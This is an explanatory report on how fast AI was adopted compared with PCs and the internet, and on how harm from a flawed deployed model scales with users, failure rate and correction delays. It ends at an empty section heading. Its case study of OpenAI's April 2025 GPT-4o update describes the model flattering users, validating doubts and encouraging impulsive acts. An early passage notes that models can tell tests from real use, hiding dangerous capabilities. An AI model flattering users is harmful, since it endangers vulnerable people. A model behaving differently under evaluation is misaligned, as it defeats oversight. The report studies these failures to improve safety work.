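# How fast AI is adopted and how quickly harms from a released model spread

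## What determines how much harm a released model does before it is corrected

Companies sometimes release artificial intelligence (AI) models with flaws that testing missed. A chatbot may encourage a user who talks about self-harm, for example, or write code with a security hole. The harm such a flaw does before the developer finds and fixes it depends on how many people use the model, how often they use it, how often the flaw leads to a bad answer, and how long the flaw remains.

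The models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning that they can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as summarising text, generating images or writing code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argued that assessment before release will miss some risks because developers cannot test every task, and because some risks arise only once a model interacts with other software and malicious users. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

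Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so officials who wait for conclusive data may leave the public unprotected. Minor harms from a released model could supply part of that evidence, but this early warning helps only if developers can correct the model faster than the harm grows.

### Models, products and APIs

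A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes such a model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over all possible words. Software typically draws a word at random from that distribution, adds it to the string and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. This means a flaw has a failure rate, the probability that one interaction produces the harmful behaviour.

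People open a product on their phones, not a model. In the example Bengio and colleagues give, GPT-5 is a model, while OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Chatterji and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models ChatGPT has used since its launch in November 2022. Between model launches, OpenAI has occasionally updated a model's weights or the system prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with every query. A flaw can therefore enter through the weights or through the parts around them, and so can a repair.

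Other companies use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A retailer might run a customer-service chatbot under its own name while another company's model produces the answers. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) described the danger of this arrangement in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and they warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of the original.

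Bommasani and colleagues also separated research on a model from its deployment in products that affect people. A model that appears only in papers and demonstrations has little direct effect on anyone. Deployment can change that immediately, and it is often an upgrade to something people already use. Their example was Google's search engine, which had 4 billion users by their count and had come to rely on the language model BERT as one of its signals. In such cases, the size of the model's audience on the first day depends on the existing product.

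### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and users reach it through an app or an API without receiving the weights. The provider can therefore log requests, filter answers, block an account or put a different model behind the same product. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a provider that finds unacceptable risks in a hosted model can restrict access or decommission the model entirely. However, some business customers call a fixed, dated version that an update to the main product does not change.

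When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer. No one can recall those copies. Bengio and colleagues note that Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites that distribute models and code, can take the files down, and that this deters many casual users. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The developer can also publish a repaired version, but cannot ensure that anyone installs it.

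A developer cannot recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company reversed its April 2025 update of GPT-4o after people found the model excessively flattering, but it could not have reversed its release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Hugging Face recorded more than 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month. Casper and colleagues add that developers generally cannot monitor open-weight models centrally, and that researchers struggle to establish how far such models have spread. But Bengio and colleagues observe that publishing a model lets many more outsiders examine it, which makes it more likely that someone finds its flaws. Open weights may in some cases help people find a flaw sooner while leaving the developer unable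 to fix it in copies already downloaded.

Hosted and open-weight models overlap. A cloud company can run an open-weight model on its own servers and sell access to it. The company can then replace its copy for its own customers, but not for anyone else.

### Counting harmful interactions

For a hosted model, a short formula gives a first estimate of the damage:

**expected harmful interactions = active users per day × interactions per user × failure rate × days live**

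A flaw is live for as long as it can reach users. Exposure is the number of interactions that take place during that time, which equals the number of users times the daily interactions per user times the number of days the flaw is live. Multiplying exposure by the failure rate gives the expected number of harmful interactions.

In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 million daily users who send five messages each, so it answers 500 million messages a day. A flawed version stays live for four days and handles 2 billion interactions. If one interaction in a million is harmful, the expected total is 2,000 harmful interactions, or 500 a day. A tester who tried a few thousand prompts before release would very probably have seen none.

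"Expected" here means the statistical average. If the failures in this example were independent, the actual total would nearly always fall between about 1,900 and 2,100. Real failures may cluster, for instance when a news event leads many people to ask the chatbot similar questions, and then the total can be much further from 2,000 in either direction.

The formula also assumes that each term stays the same from day to day. If a term changes, each day's total has to be calculated separately and the results added up. Suppose the provider in the example had moved its users to the flawed version gradually, reaching 10 per cent of them on the first day, 50 per cent on the second and everyone on the third and fourth. The expected total would be 50 + 250 + 500 + 500, or 1,300 instead of 2,000.

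The hypothetical audience is modest by current standards. Chatterji and colleagues counted an average of 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At a constant rate of one harmful failure per million messages, that growth would have raised the number of harmful interactions from about 450 to about 2,600 a day. Neither message count includes business plans or API requests.

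Companies tend to publish weekly or monthly user counts, and treating these as daily counts in the formula would overstate exposure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, a figure that counts someone who opens the app once a week the same as someone who opens it every day. Message counts avoid this problem where they exist. Chatterji and colleagues cite figures for July 2025 of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users, or about 3.7 messages per user per day. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.4 billion messages a day, but this is a rough guess. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often as time goes on, so the 2025 rate may be out of date.

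The failure rate is even harder to estimate because it depends on what people ask. The rate in one kind of conversation can be much higher than the average over all interactions. Chatterji and colleagues classified 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection. A flaw that affected one in 10,000 of those messages and no others would have an overall failure rate of about two in a million. Someone who tested the model only on recipes and spreadsheets would not find it.

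### Detection delay and correction delay

The last term of the formula, the days live, is the sum of the detection delay and the correction delay. The detection delay runs from the moment the flaw goes live until someone able to act recognises it. The correction delay runs from then until the flaw no longer reaches users. If the four days in the invented example consist of three days of detection and one of correction, 1,500 of the 2,000 harmful interactions happen before anyone able to act recognises the flaw. Halving the correction delay would then prevent 250 harmful interactions, while halving the detection delay would prevent 750.

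People who run computer systems have long measured similar delays. Wiz's *MTTD and MTTR*, a guide from a cloud-security company, distinguishes the mean time to detect an incident from the mean time to respond, which covers everything from detection to full repair. ISACA's *The (Hidden) Cost of Handling Events and Incidents*, from a professional association for information-systems auditors, compares an undetected incident to a continuous loss of cash. The analogy with AI is imperfect because a server that stops working usually sets off an alarm, whereas a chatbot that gives bad advice in fluent prose looks much like a working one on its operator's monitoring tools. Users may also notice a flaw well before the provider does. The definition includes the words "able to act" for this reason, so complaints on social media do not end the detection delay until they reach someone who can change the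 model.

The start of the harm can also be uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues describe risks that arise when users or researchers discover how to get more out of a deployed model, for example by connecting it to new tools. Harmful use may then begin months after release, without any change to the weights.

O'Brien and colleagues treat monitoring and carrying out a correction as separate stages of incident response, each with its own preparations. Monitoring requires data from real use and people to analyse it. Carrying out a correction requires someone with the authority to decide, a fallback for customers, and a model still under the developer's control. They cite two early withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it produced false information. Neither had been around long enough for other businesses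 to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw models that many other products rely on.

A provider can reduce the harm before it has fully repaired the model. Most of the measures that O'Brien and colleagues list affect a term in the formula other than days live. Blocking certain users lowers the number of active users, capping prompts per hour lowers the interactions per user, and filtering outputs lowers the failure rate. Only shutting down or replacing the model stops the days live from increasing. If the weights are open, the provider cannot enforce any of these measures, and the correction delay may never end.

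### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts harmful interactions without weighting them by severity, so an insulting reply and a fatal piece of medical advice each count as one. A business that can put a price on its incidents can account for severity by multiplying the count by what ISACA calls the single-loss expectancy, the estimated loss from one event. Injuries and deaths are harder to price. An average severity would also be a poor measure of a flaw whose damage comes almost entirely from one extreme case.

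Harm can continue after the fix. If a flawed model writes code with a security hole on Tuesday and the provider restores the old version of the model on Friday, that code is still running in someone's product. Someone who followed the model's bad financial advice has already moved their money. For such flaws, the number of days the model was live measures only how long it was causing new harm.

The failure rate can also climb while the flaw is live, because a person who finds a prompt that yields something harmful can post it for others to use on purpose. Suppose the invented example again starts with 500 harmful interactions on the first day, but the number doubles each day. The four days then bring 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, a total of 7,500. Correcting the model one day sooner would prevent more than half of these, compared with a quarter if the number stayed at 500 a day.

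Finally, the formula leaves out what is done with an answer. A person may recognise a bad answer and not act on it, but software that acts on outputs may carry it out. One consumer example is OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that the company introduced in September 2026. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes them as always on and able to act without a prompt. They watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites and, with permission, sign in to accounts, though the user still has to confirm every payment. Because a dot can start work without a message from its user, a count of messages would miss part of what it does.

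## How fast people and firms took up AI compared with earlier technologies

A flaw in a chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people because so many use it. The usual evidence for how fast people took up chatbots is a rough estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in November 2022. Surveys give firmer evidence of adoption, meaning the share of people or firms that use a technology, but their results depend on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Comparisons with earlier technologies also depend on when the count starts.

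### The estimate of 100 million users

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published the figure in a research note on 1 February 2023. *The A.I. revolution is here* (Bove, 2023) reports that they wrote that they could not recall a consumer app growing faster in 20 years of following internet companies. They said TikTok took nine months to reach 100 million monthly users and Instagram took about two and a half years.

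The analysts used traffic estimates from Similarweb, an outside company that tracks website visits, rather than counts of accounts. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million unique visitors a day in January 2023, more than double the December level. Such estimates generally count browsers or devices, so a person who uses both a laptop and a phone may be counted twice.

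Estimating monthly users from daily visitors also requires knowing how often the same people return. Thirteen million visitors a day for 31 days makes about 400 million visits, counting each person once a day. That would be 100 million people if each came on four days of the month, but only 50 million if each came on eight.

OpenAI's own figures came later and counted weekly rather than monthly users. Willison (2024) quotes a report that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users in August 2024, twice as many as in November 2023. That implies about 100 million weekly users in November 2023, ten months after the period covered by UBS's monthly estimate. Both figures can be right, because someone who tried ChatGPT once in January 2023 would count towards the total for that month but for only one week. The regular audience in early 2023 was probably well below 100 million.

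At least one later launch had a faster start. According to Elfsight, a company that sells website tools, Meta's social network Threads reached a million users within about an hour of its launch in July 2023, compared with five days for ChatGPT. But people joined Threads with their existing Instagram accounts, so Meta was drawing on an audience built over more than a decade. ChatGPT had no sister product to draw on, but almost everyone in rich countries already used the internet, which matters when comparing its adoption with that of older technologies.

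### Surveys of generative AI use

Companies report user counts for their own products, while a survey can cover all products and include people who use none. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) describe their survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* as the first nationally representative US survey of generative AI use at work and at home. They added questions to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, and collected more than 10,000 responses in August and November 2024.

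The respondents came from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the population. Bick and colleagues set targets for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. They then weighted the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the US government's main labour-market survey.

Respondents first read that generative AI is AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. A quarter of them had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions. The others said whether they used it for their job and whether they used it outside their job. The wording follows questions the government had asked about computers since 1984, which makes the comparison with the personal computer (PC) possible. Neither question sets a minimum frequency, so someone who uses generative AI only once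 every few months can truthfully answer yes.

In this survey, 39.6 per cent of adults used generative AI. About 32 per cent had used it in the previous week, and 9 per cent every day. Among employed people, 26.5 per cent used it for work.

People who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than other people, so Bick and colleagues compared their results with a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 29 per cent who reported using it in the later online survey. The dates and questions differ, but a very large bias would probably have produced a wider gap.

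Bick and colleagues compared technologies by counting the years since each one's first mass-market product. They dated the PC from the IBM PC in 1981, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from ChatGPT in 2022. Generative AI had reached 39 per cent of adults after two years, compared with about 20 per cent for the internet after two years and 20 per cent for the PC after three.

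Almost all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work, which was 34 per cent for AI and 5 per cent for the PC. Use at work was similar, at 27 per cent for AI and 25 per cent for the PC. Bick and colleagues point to cost as a likely reason. A PC was expensive and the internet required a modem and a subscription, while anyone could try ChatGPT for free. AI also spread quickly partly because the PC and the internet were already widespread. By 2022 nearly 97 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, so most people already had what they needed to use it.

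The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in 2026, raises the figure for late 2024 to 45 per cent and describes adoption at work as faster than the PC's, where the working paper had called it equally fast. The survey now runs every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows an increase from 44.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) shows use for work rising from 33.3 to 45.2 per cent of employed adults over the same period. Measuring overall growth from the working paper's 39.6 per cent would overstate it by five percentage points.

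### Where to start the clock

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use the same survey but reach a more modest conclusion about how fast AI was adopted. They divide a technology's early history into a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard, and count years of adoption from the first usable product. For AI, they choose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, as the first usable product and ChatGPT as the mass standard. For the PC, they choose the Apple II and two rivals, which appeared in 1977, as the first usable products and the IBM PC as the mass standard. They still count the internet from 1995.

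Counting years this way, Esposito and Zhang find that AI adoption at home reached 39 to 45 per cent of adults in years five and six, about the share of households that had internet access in year five. The two measures are not quite the same, because a household with access may include people who never go online. Esposito and Zhang describe AI's spread at work as "fast but not without precedent".

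The table below applies both clocks to the figures for mid-2026. The historical numbers come from Bick and colleagues and from Esposito and Zhang. Where no internet survey was done at the right age, the figure is a straight-line interpolation between the nearest surveys.

| Measure | Starting dates | AI | PC | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use at work | ChatGPT, IBM PC, 1995 | 45% after 3.5 years | 25% after 3 years | about 20% after 3.5 years |
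| Use at work | GPT-2, Apple II, 1995 | 45% after 7 years | 25% after 7 years | 42% after 7 years |
| Any use | ChatGPT, IBM PC, 1995 | 62% after 3.5 years | 20% after 3 years | about 32% after 3.5 years |
| Any use | GPT-2, Apple II, 1995 | 62% after 7 years | 20% after 7 years | 60% after 7 years |

AI has spread much faster than the PC whichever starting dates are used, because Esposito and Zhang's earlier dates move the start of both technologies back by about four years. The choice matters for the comparison with the internet, whose starting date doesn't change. AI has spread about twice as fast as the internet if it began with ChatGPT, but at roughly the same speed if it began with GPT-2.

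GPT-2 seems a poor match for the commercial internet of 1995, because it was a model for programmers to download and experiment with, and OpenAI offered the public no product built on it. A closer match might be the World Wide Web of 1991, which was also usable mainly by people with technical skills. Counted from 1991, internet use reached 16 per cent of workers in year six, so AI is again well ahead, at 45 per cent in year seven.

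The best starting date also depends on the question. Esposito and Zhang study how employment adjusts to a new technology, and an earlier date can suit that question because firms had some warning of language models before 2022. ChatGPT's release date is more useful for studying the spread of harm, because a flaw can reach the public only through something the public uses.

Comparisons between individual products also depend on the start date. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts the time Facebook took to reach a billion users at six years, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* puts it at eight and a half. The longer figure counts from 2004, when Facebook opened to students at Harvard. The shorter one probably counts from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. ChatGPT was faster than Facebook by either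 figure.

Comparing technologies at the same level of use avoids the need to choose a date. In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) matched generative AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 to the year when a similar share of each country's people used the internet. The typical gap in use between people with high and low formal education was 29 percentage points for AI and 56 for the internet. This suggests that AI's early users are a broader group than the internet's were, at least in these countries. The countries are not representative, because the method excluded most places where the internet spread early, and Watanabe cautions that readers cannot verify when he wrote the analysis plan.

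In Watanabe's data, adoption also varies by place and age. In 2025, 32.7 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 across the European Union had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 17.8 per cent in Romania. Among EU residents aged 16 to 24, the share was 63.8 per cent.

### Weekly and daily use

The share of people who use AI at any frequency is a poor measure of exposure to its flaws, because occasional users have few interactions in which to meet one. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which collects results from several surveys, puts US adoption at 62 per cent in May 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of those users used AI every week, but only a quarter used it every day, which implies that about 55 per cent of adults were weekly users and about 15 per cent daily.

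Another survey from the same month found more weekly AI users than Stanford found in total. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of US adults surveyed by the polling company Edison Research at SSRS had used an AI platform in the past week, up from 52 per cent in February. Each survey sampled about 1,000 adults, according to SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), so sampling error alone could put the true increase anywhere between about 9 and 17 points. Question wording also affects the results, because asking about a list of named chatbots may remind people of uses they would not call "generative AI".

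Most US employees still do not use AI at work every day. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees, 13 per cent used AI daily and 28 per cent used it at least a few times a week, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. The 50 per cent in that headline includes anyone who used it at all during a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Hartley and colleagues found a decrease in AI use for work, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues found increases.

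ChatGPT's weekly user count is the best available measure of how many people use a single product directly. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and expected 700 million that August, according to its head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The total includes free, business and education plans (Newsio, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users*, 2025).

Growth then slowed. OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) described the delay as the first real sign that the company was missing its own forecasts. Growth picked up again almost immediately. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI reached a billion users in August 2026 and 1.2 billion in late September. The most recent figure, which Mediasat reported from a press briefing on 2 December,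 is still "more than 1.2 billion". Nobody outside OpenAI has verified these numbers, but unlike the UBS estimate, they are OpenAI's counts of its own users.

### Firms and APIs

Adoption among firms is lower. Esposito and Zhang report that in the US Census Bureau's regular survey of employers, 3.7 per cent used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10 per cent in October 2025. The bureau then widened its question to cover AI in any business function, and the share was 17 per cent in November 2025. Much of that sudden rise must come from the new wording. Under the broader question, the share reached 24 per cent in October 2026, the latest figure.

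Even under the old question, adoption grew by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Allen compares the Census figure of about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025 with the 41 per cent of workers who reported using generative AI for their jobs that November. Part of the gap arises because a share of firms counts a café with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000, and small firms are far more numerous. Another explanation, from Bick and colleagues, is that employees often start using a tool before their employer adopts it.

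Surveys also miss people who use a model without knowing it, as some do when they write to a retailer's customer-service chatbot. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that self-reports may leave out AI built into other software. Some of this use appears in API volume, which providers usually report in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) said that 4 million developers had built with its models and that its API processed 6 billion tokens a minute. In 2026 the API was processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase*. API volume thus grew about two and a half times while ChatGPT's weekly users rose from over 800 million to over 900 million.

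This does not mean that two and a half times as many people were using products built on the API, because a single customer can use a very large number of tokens. OpenAI's chief executive said the company's largest user consumes 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*). About 6,500 customers of that size would account for all of the API's 15 billion tokens a minute. Prices also affect the total, and so does task length, since a program that works through a long document uses many more tokens than one that answers a short question. Token counts help track how much work a provider's models do, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how many people a flaw in the API would affect.

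### Will AI spread slowly or quickly through consequential work?

So far AI has spread fastest where it is free to try and mistakes have minor consequences. Researchers disagree about how quickly it will spread to work where mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of applications and the adoption of those applications, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They expect this to take longest in safety-critical areas, where institutions have to test a system before relying on it and regulation adds more checks. They also object to comparing AI adoption with PC adoption because the comparison ignores how many hours people spend with each technology and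 how much a PC cost.

Adoption does look smaller when measured by hours of use. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* estimates that generative AI assists between 1 and 7 per cent of all US work hours. History also offers some support. Esposito and Zhang note that electric motors supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896, and that factories had to change their layouts and production processes to use them well.

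The most detailed evidence on current AI use at work comes from Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* In four survey waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which they performed and which they used AI for. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI, but the share exceeded 70 per cent in only one occupation in six, and in no single task. Use was lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. Bick and colleagues suggest that questions of responsibility and liability may hold back use in those of these tasks that concern care or safety.

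Forecasts by AI researchers also imply a long delay between capability and deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey whose median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. These forecasts are weak evidence because the estimate for full automation had moved by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, in the one year since the previous survey.

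AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help with its own adoption. A language model can write the code that connects it to a company's database, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. An agent that can browse websites, such as one of OpenAI's dots, may not need a special connection. Mediasat reports that OpenAI switched dots on by default for its large business customers. Those customers no longer have to decide to install the agent, but this doesn't show how many employees use it.

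Experience may also speed adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs include tasks well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They suggest that people learn to use AI once and then apply the skill elsewhere. New companies could also speed adoption, since they have no old procedures to redesign. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10 to 20 per cent more firm formation in industries where AI can help with starting a business, but those studies don't measure how much the new firms rely on AI.

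The disagreement is about which obstacles matter most. If the main obstacles are a shortage of programmers and unfamiliarity with the tools, AI can remove many of them and adoption could accelerate. If they are liability, regulation and the need for evidence that a system works, better models will help less, because a hospital is still responsible for a wrong diagnosis. For now, firms' own expectations are closer to the cautious view. In the surveys of executives in seven countries that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises, a net 4 per cent of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

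These obstacles slow official deployment, but they do much less to stop an employee from asking a chatbot. A nurse can check a dose on her phone while her hospital is still deciding whether to buy an AI system, and a caseworker can paste a file into ChatGPT without telling anyone. A flaw in a consumer product can therefore affect important decisions before an institution has chosen to use AI for them, and the institution will have no record of it.

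## How a model update reaches users who are already there

The provider of a hosted model decides when users move to a new version. It replaces the model on its own servers, and people who open the app afterward get the new version without installing anything. A rollout, the process of moving users from one version to another, can take as little as a day. Once a product has a large audience, a flaw in an update therefore spreads as fast as the rollout and doesn't depend on how quickly new people adopt the product.

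ChatGPT gained users unusually fast in 2025, but a model update reached its existing users much faster. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) puts its weekly users at 500 million in March and more than 800 million in early October, which is growth of about a quarter of a per cent a day, or 1 per cent over four days. A flaw that affected only people who joined during four days that spring would have reached about 5 million people. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, it moved existing users, who were about a hundred times as numerous, to the new version in about a day.

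Adoption still determines how many users an update can reach. In the formula for expected harmful interactions, adoption changes the number of active users over months, while a rollout changes how many of them have the flawed version within hours. Returning users to an earlier version, called a rollback, can be about as quick.

### The steps of an update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published days after OpenAI withdrew the April update, explains how the company updates ChatGPT's models. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them into one candidate model.

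Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight engineers give each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

Staff first test the candidate offline, by running it on fixed sets of prompts before any user sees it. These tests are easy to repeat for every candidate and can catch a decline in maths or coding, for example, but they cannot catch a behaviour that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's safety tests at this stage could block a launch, but in spring 2025 they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. The company also measured deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress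 rather than to decide whether to release a model.

Expert trials can catch faults that no one anticipated. OpenAI's staff talk to each candidate model to judge whether its answers seem helpful and appropriate, which they informally call a "vibe check". For the most advanced models, people inside and outside the company also try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming. However, a tester has time for relatively few conversations and may struggle to prove that a bad impression reflects a real problem.

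The provider then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users, normally chosen at random, and comparing them with users who still have the old one. Since the groups are otherwise alike, any clear difference between them is probably due to the new model. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. An A/B test covers requests that testers would never think of, but it reveals a flaw only if the flaw affects something the provider measures.

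In a staged rollout, the provider then raises the share of users on the new version in steps and watches for problems before each increase. This can expose faults that appear only under heavy load and some failures too rare for a small test to find. It prevents more harm if the provider can recognise a flaw before most users have moved. Suppose a provider moves 5 per cent of users on Monday and everyone else on Tuesday, but needs until Thursday to recognise a flaw. The Monday stage then prevents very little harm. Keeping the update at 5 per cent until Thursday would cut exposure by about 95 per cent, provided that complaints from those users were enough to reveal the flaw just as quickly.

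Full release provides the largest sample and the most public scrutiny, but by then every user of the product can encounter the flaw.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

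Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for this tendency to please or agree with the user. OpenAI wrote that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The company monitored the update for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a post from Tuesday 29 April in which Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users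 later that day.

OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout to detect the problem, and about two more to correct it. The new system prompt reduced the harm during those last two days, but OpenAI has not published a measurement of the reduction.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases memory made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,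 blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

### Why the tests passed

The offline tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had tried several candidates on users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it every day.

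None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and that some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the flaw before most users saw it, but had not persuaded those who could stop the release.

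OpenAI launched the update because the numbers were favourable, despite a few testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. That does not mean every such doubt should stop a launch. The public knows about these testers because they were right, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked a model that turned out to be fine.

### How many people the update could have affected

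The flawed version was live for about five days, so ChatGPT's weekly user count of 500 million is a reasonable upper limit on how many people used it. The true number was lower because some people use ChatGPT only once a week and paying users could choose other models.

By a rough estimate, users sent the updated model at most 8 billion messages. If growth was steady, the message counts from Chatterji and colleagues for June 2024 and June 2025 imply about 2 billion messages a day in late April 2025. The update reached everyone for about three days and a changing share of users for about a day on either side, which is equivalent to about four full days. The total is an upper limit because it assumes every message went to GPT-4o.

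Nobody has published a failure rate, so the number of harmful answers cannot be calculated. If the update made one answer in a million harmful, the total would be 8,000; if it made one in 10,000 harmful, 800,000. The rate also changed on Sunday night with the new system prompt. Sycophancy is partly a matter of degree, so any count depends on where one draws the line between a warm answer and a harmful one.

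GG, the version that OpenAI restored, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had this fault, but OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed HH's excess sycophancy but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same flaw. OpenAI did not introduce a less validating default model until GPT-5 in August.

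This makes it hard to attribute any particular injury to those five days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The reporters do not break the cases down by model version.

### What a small trial can show

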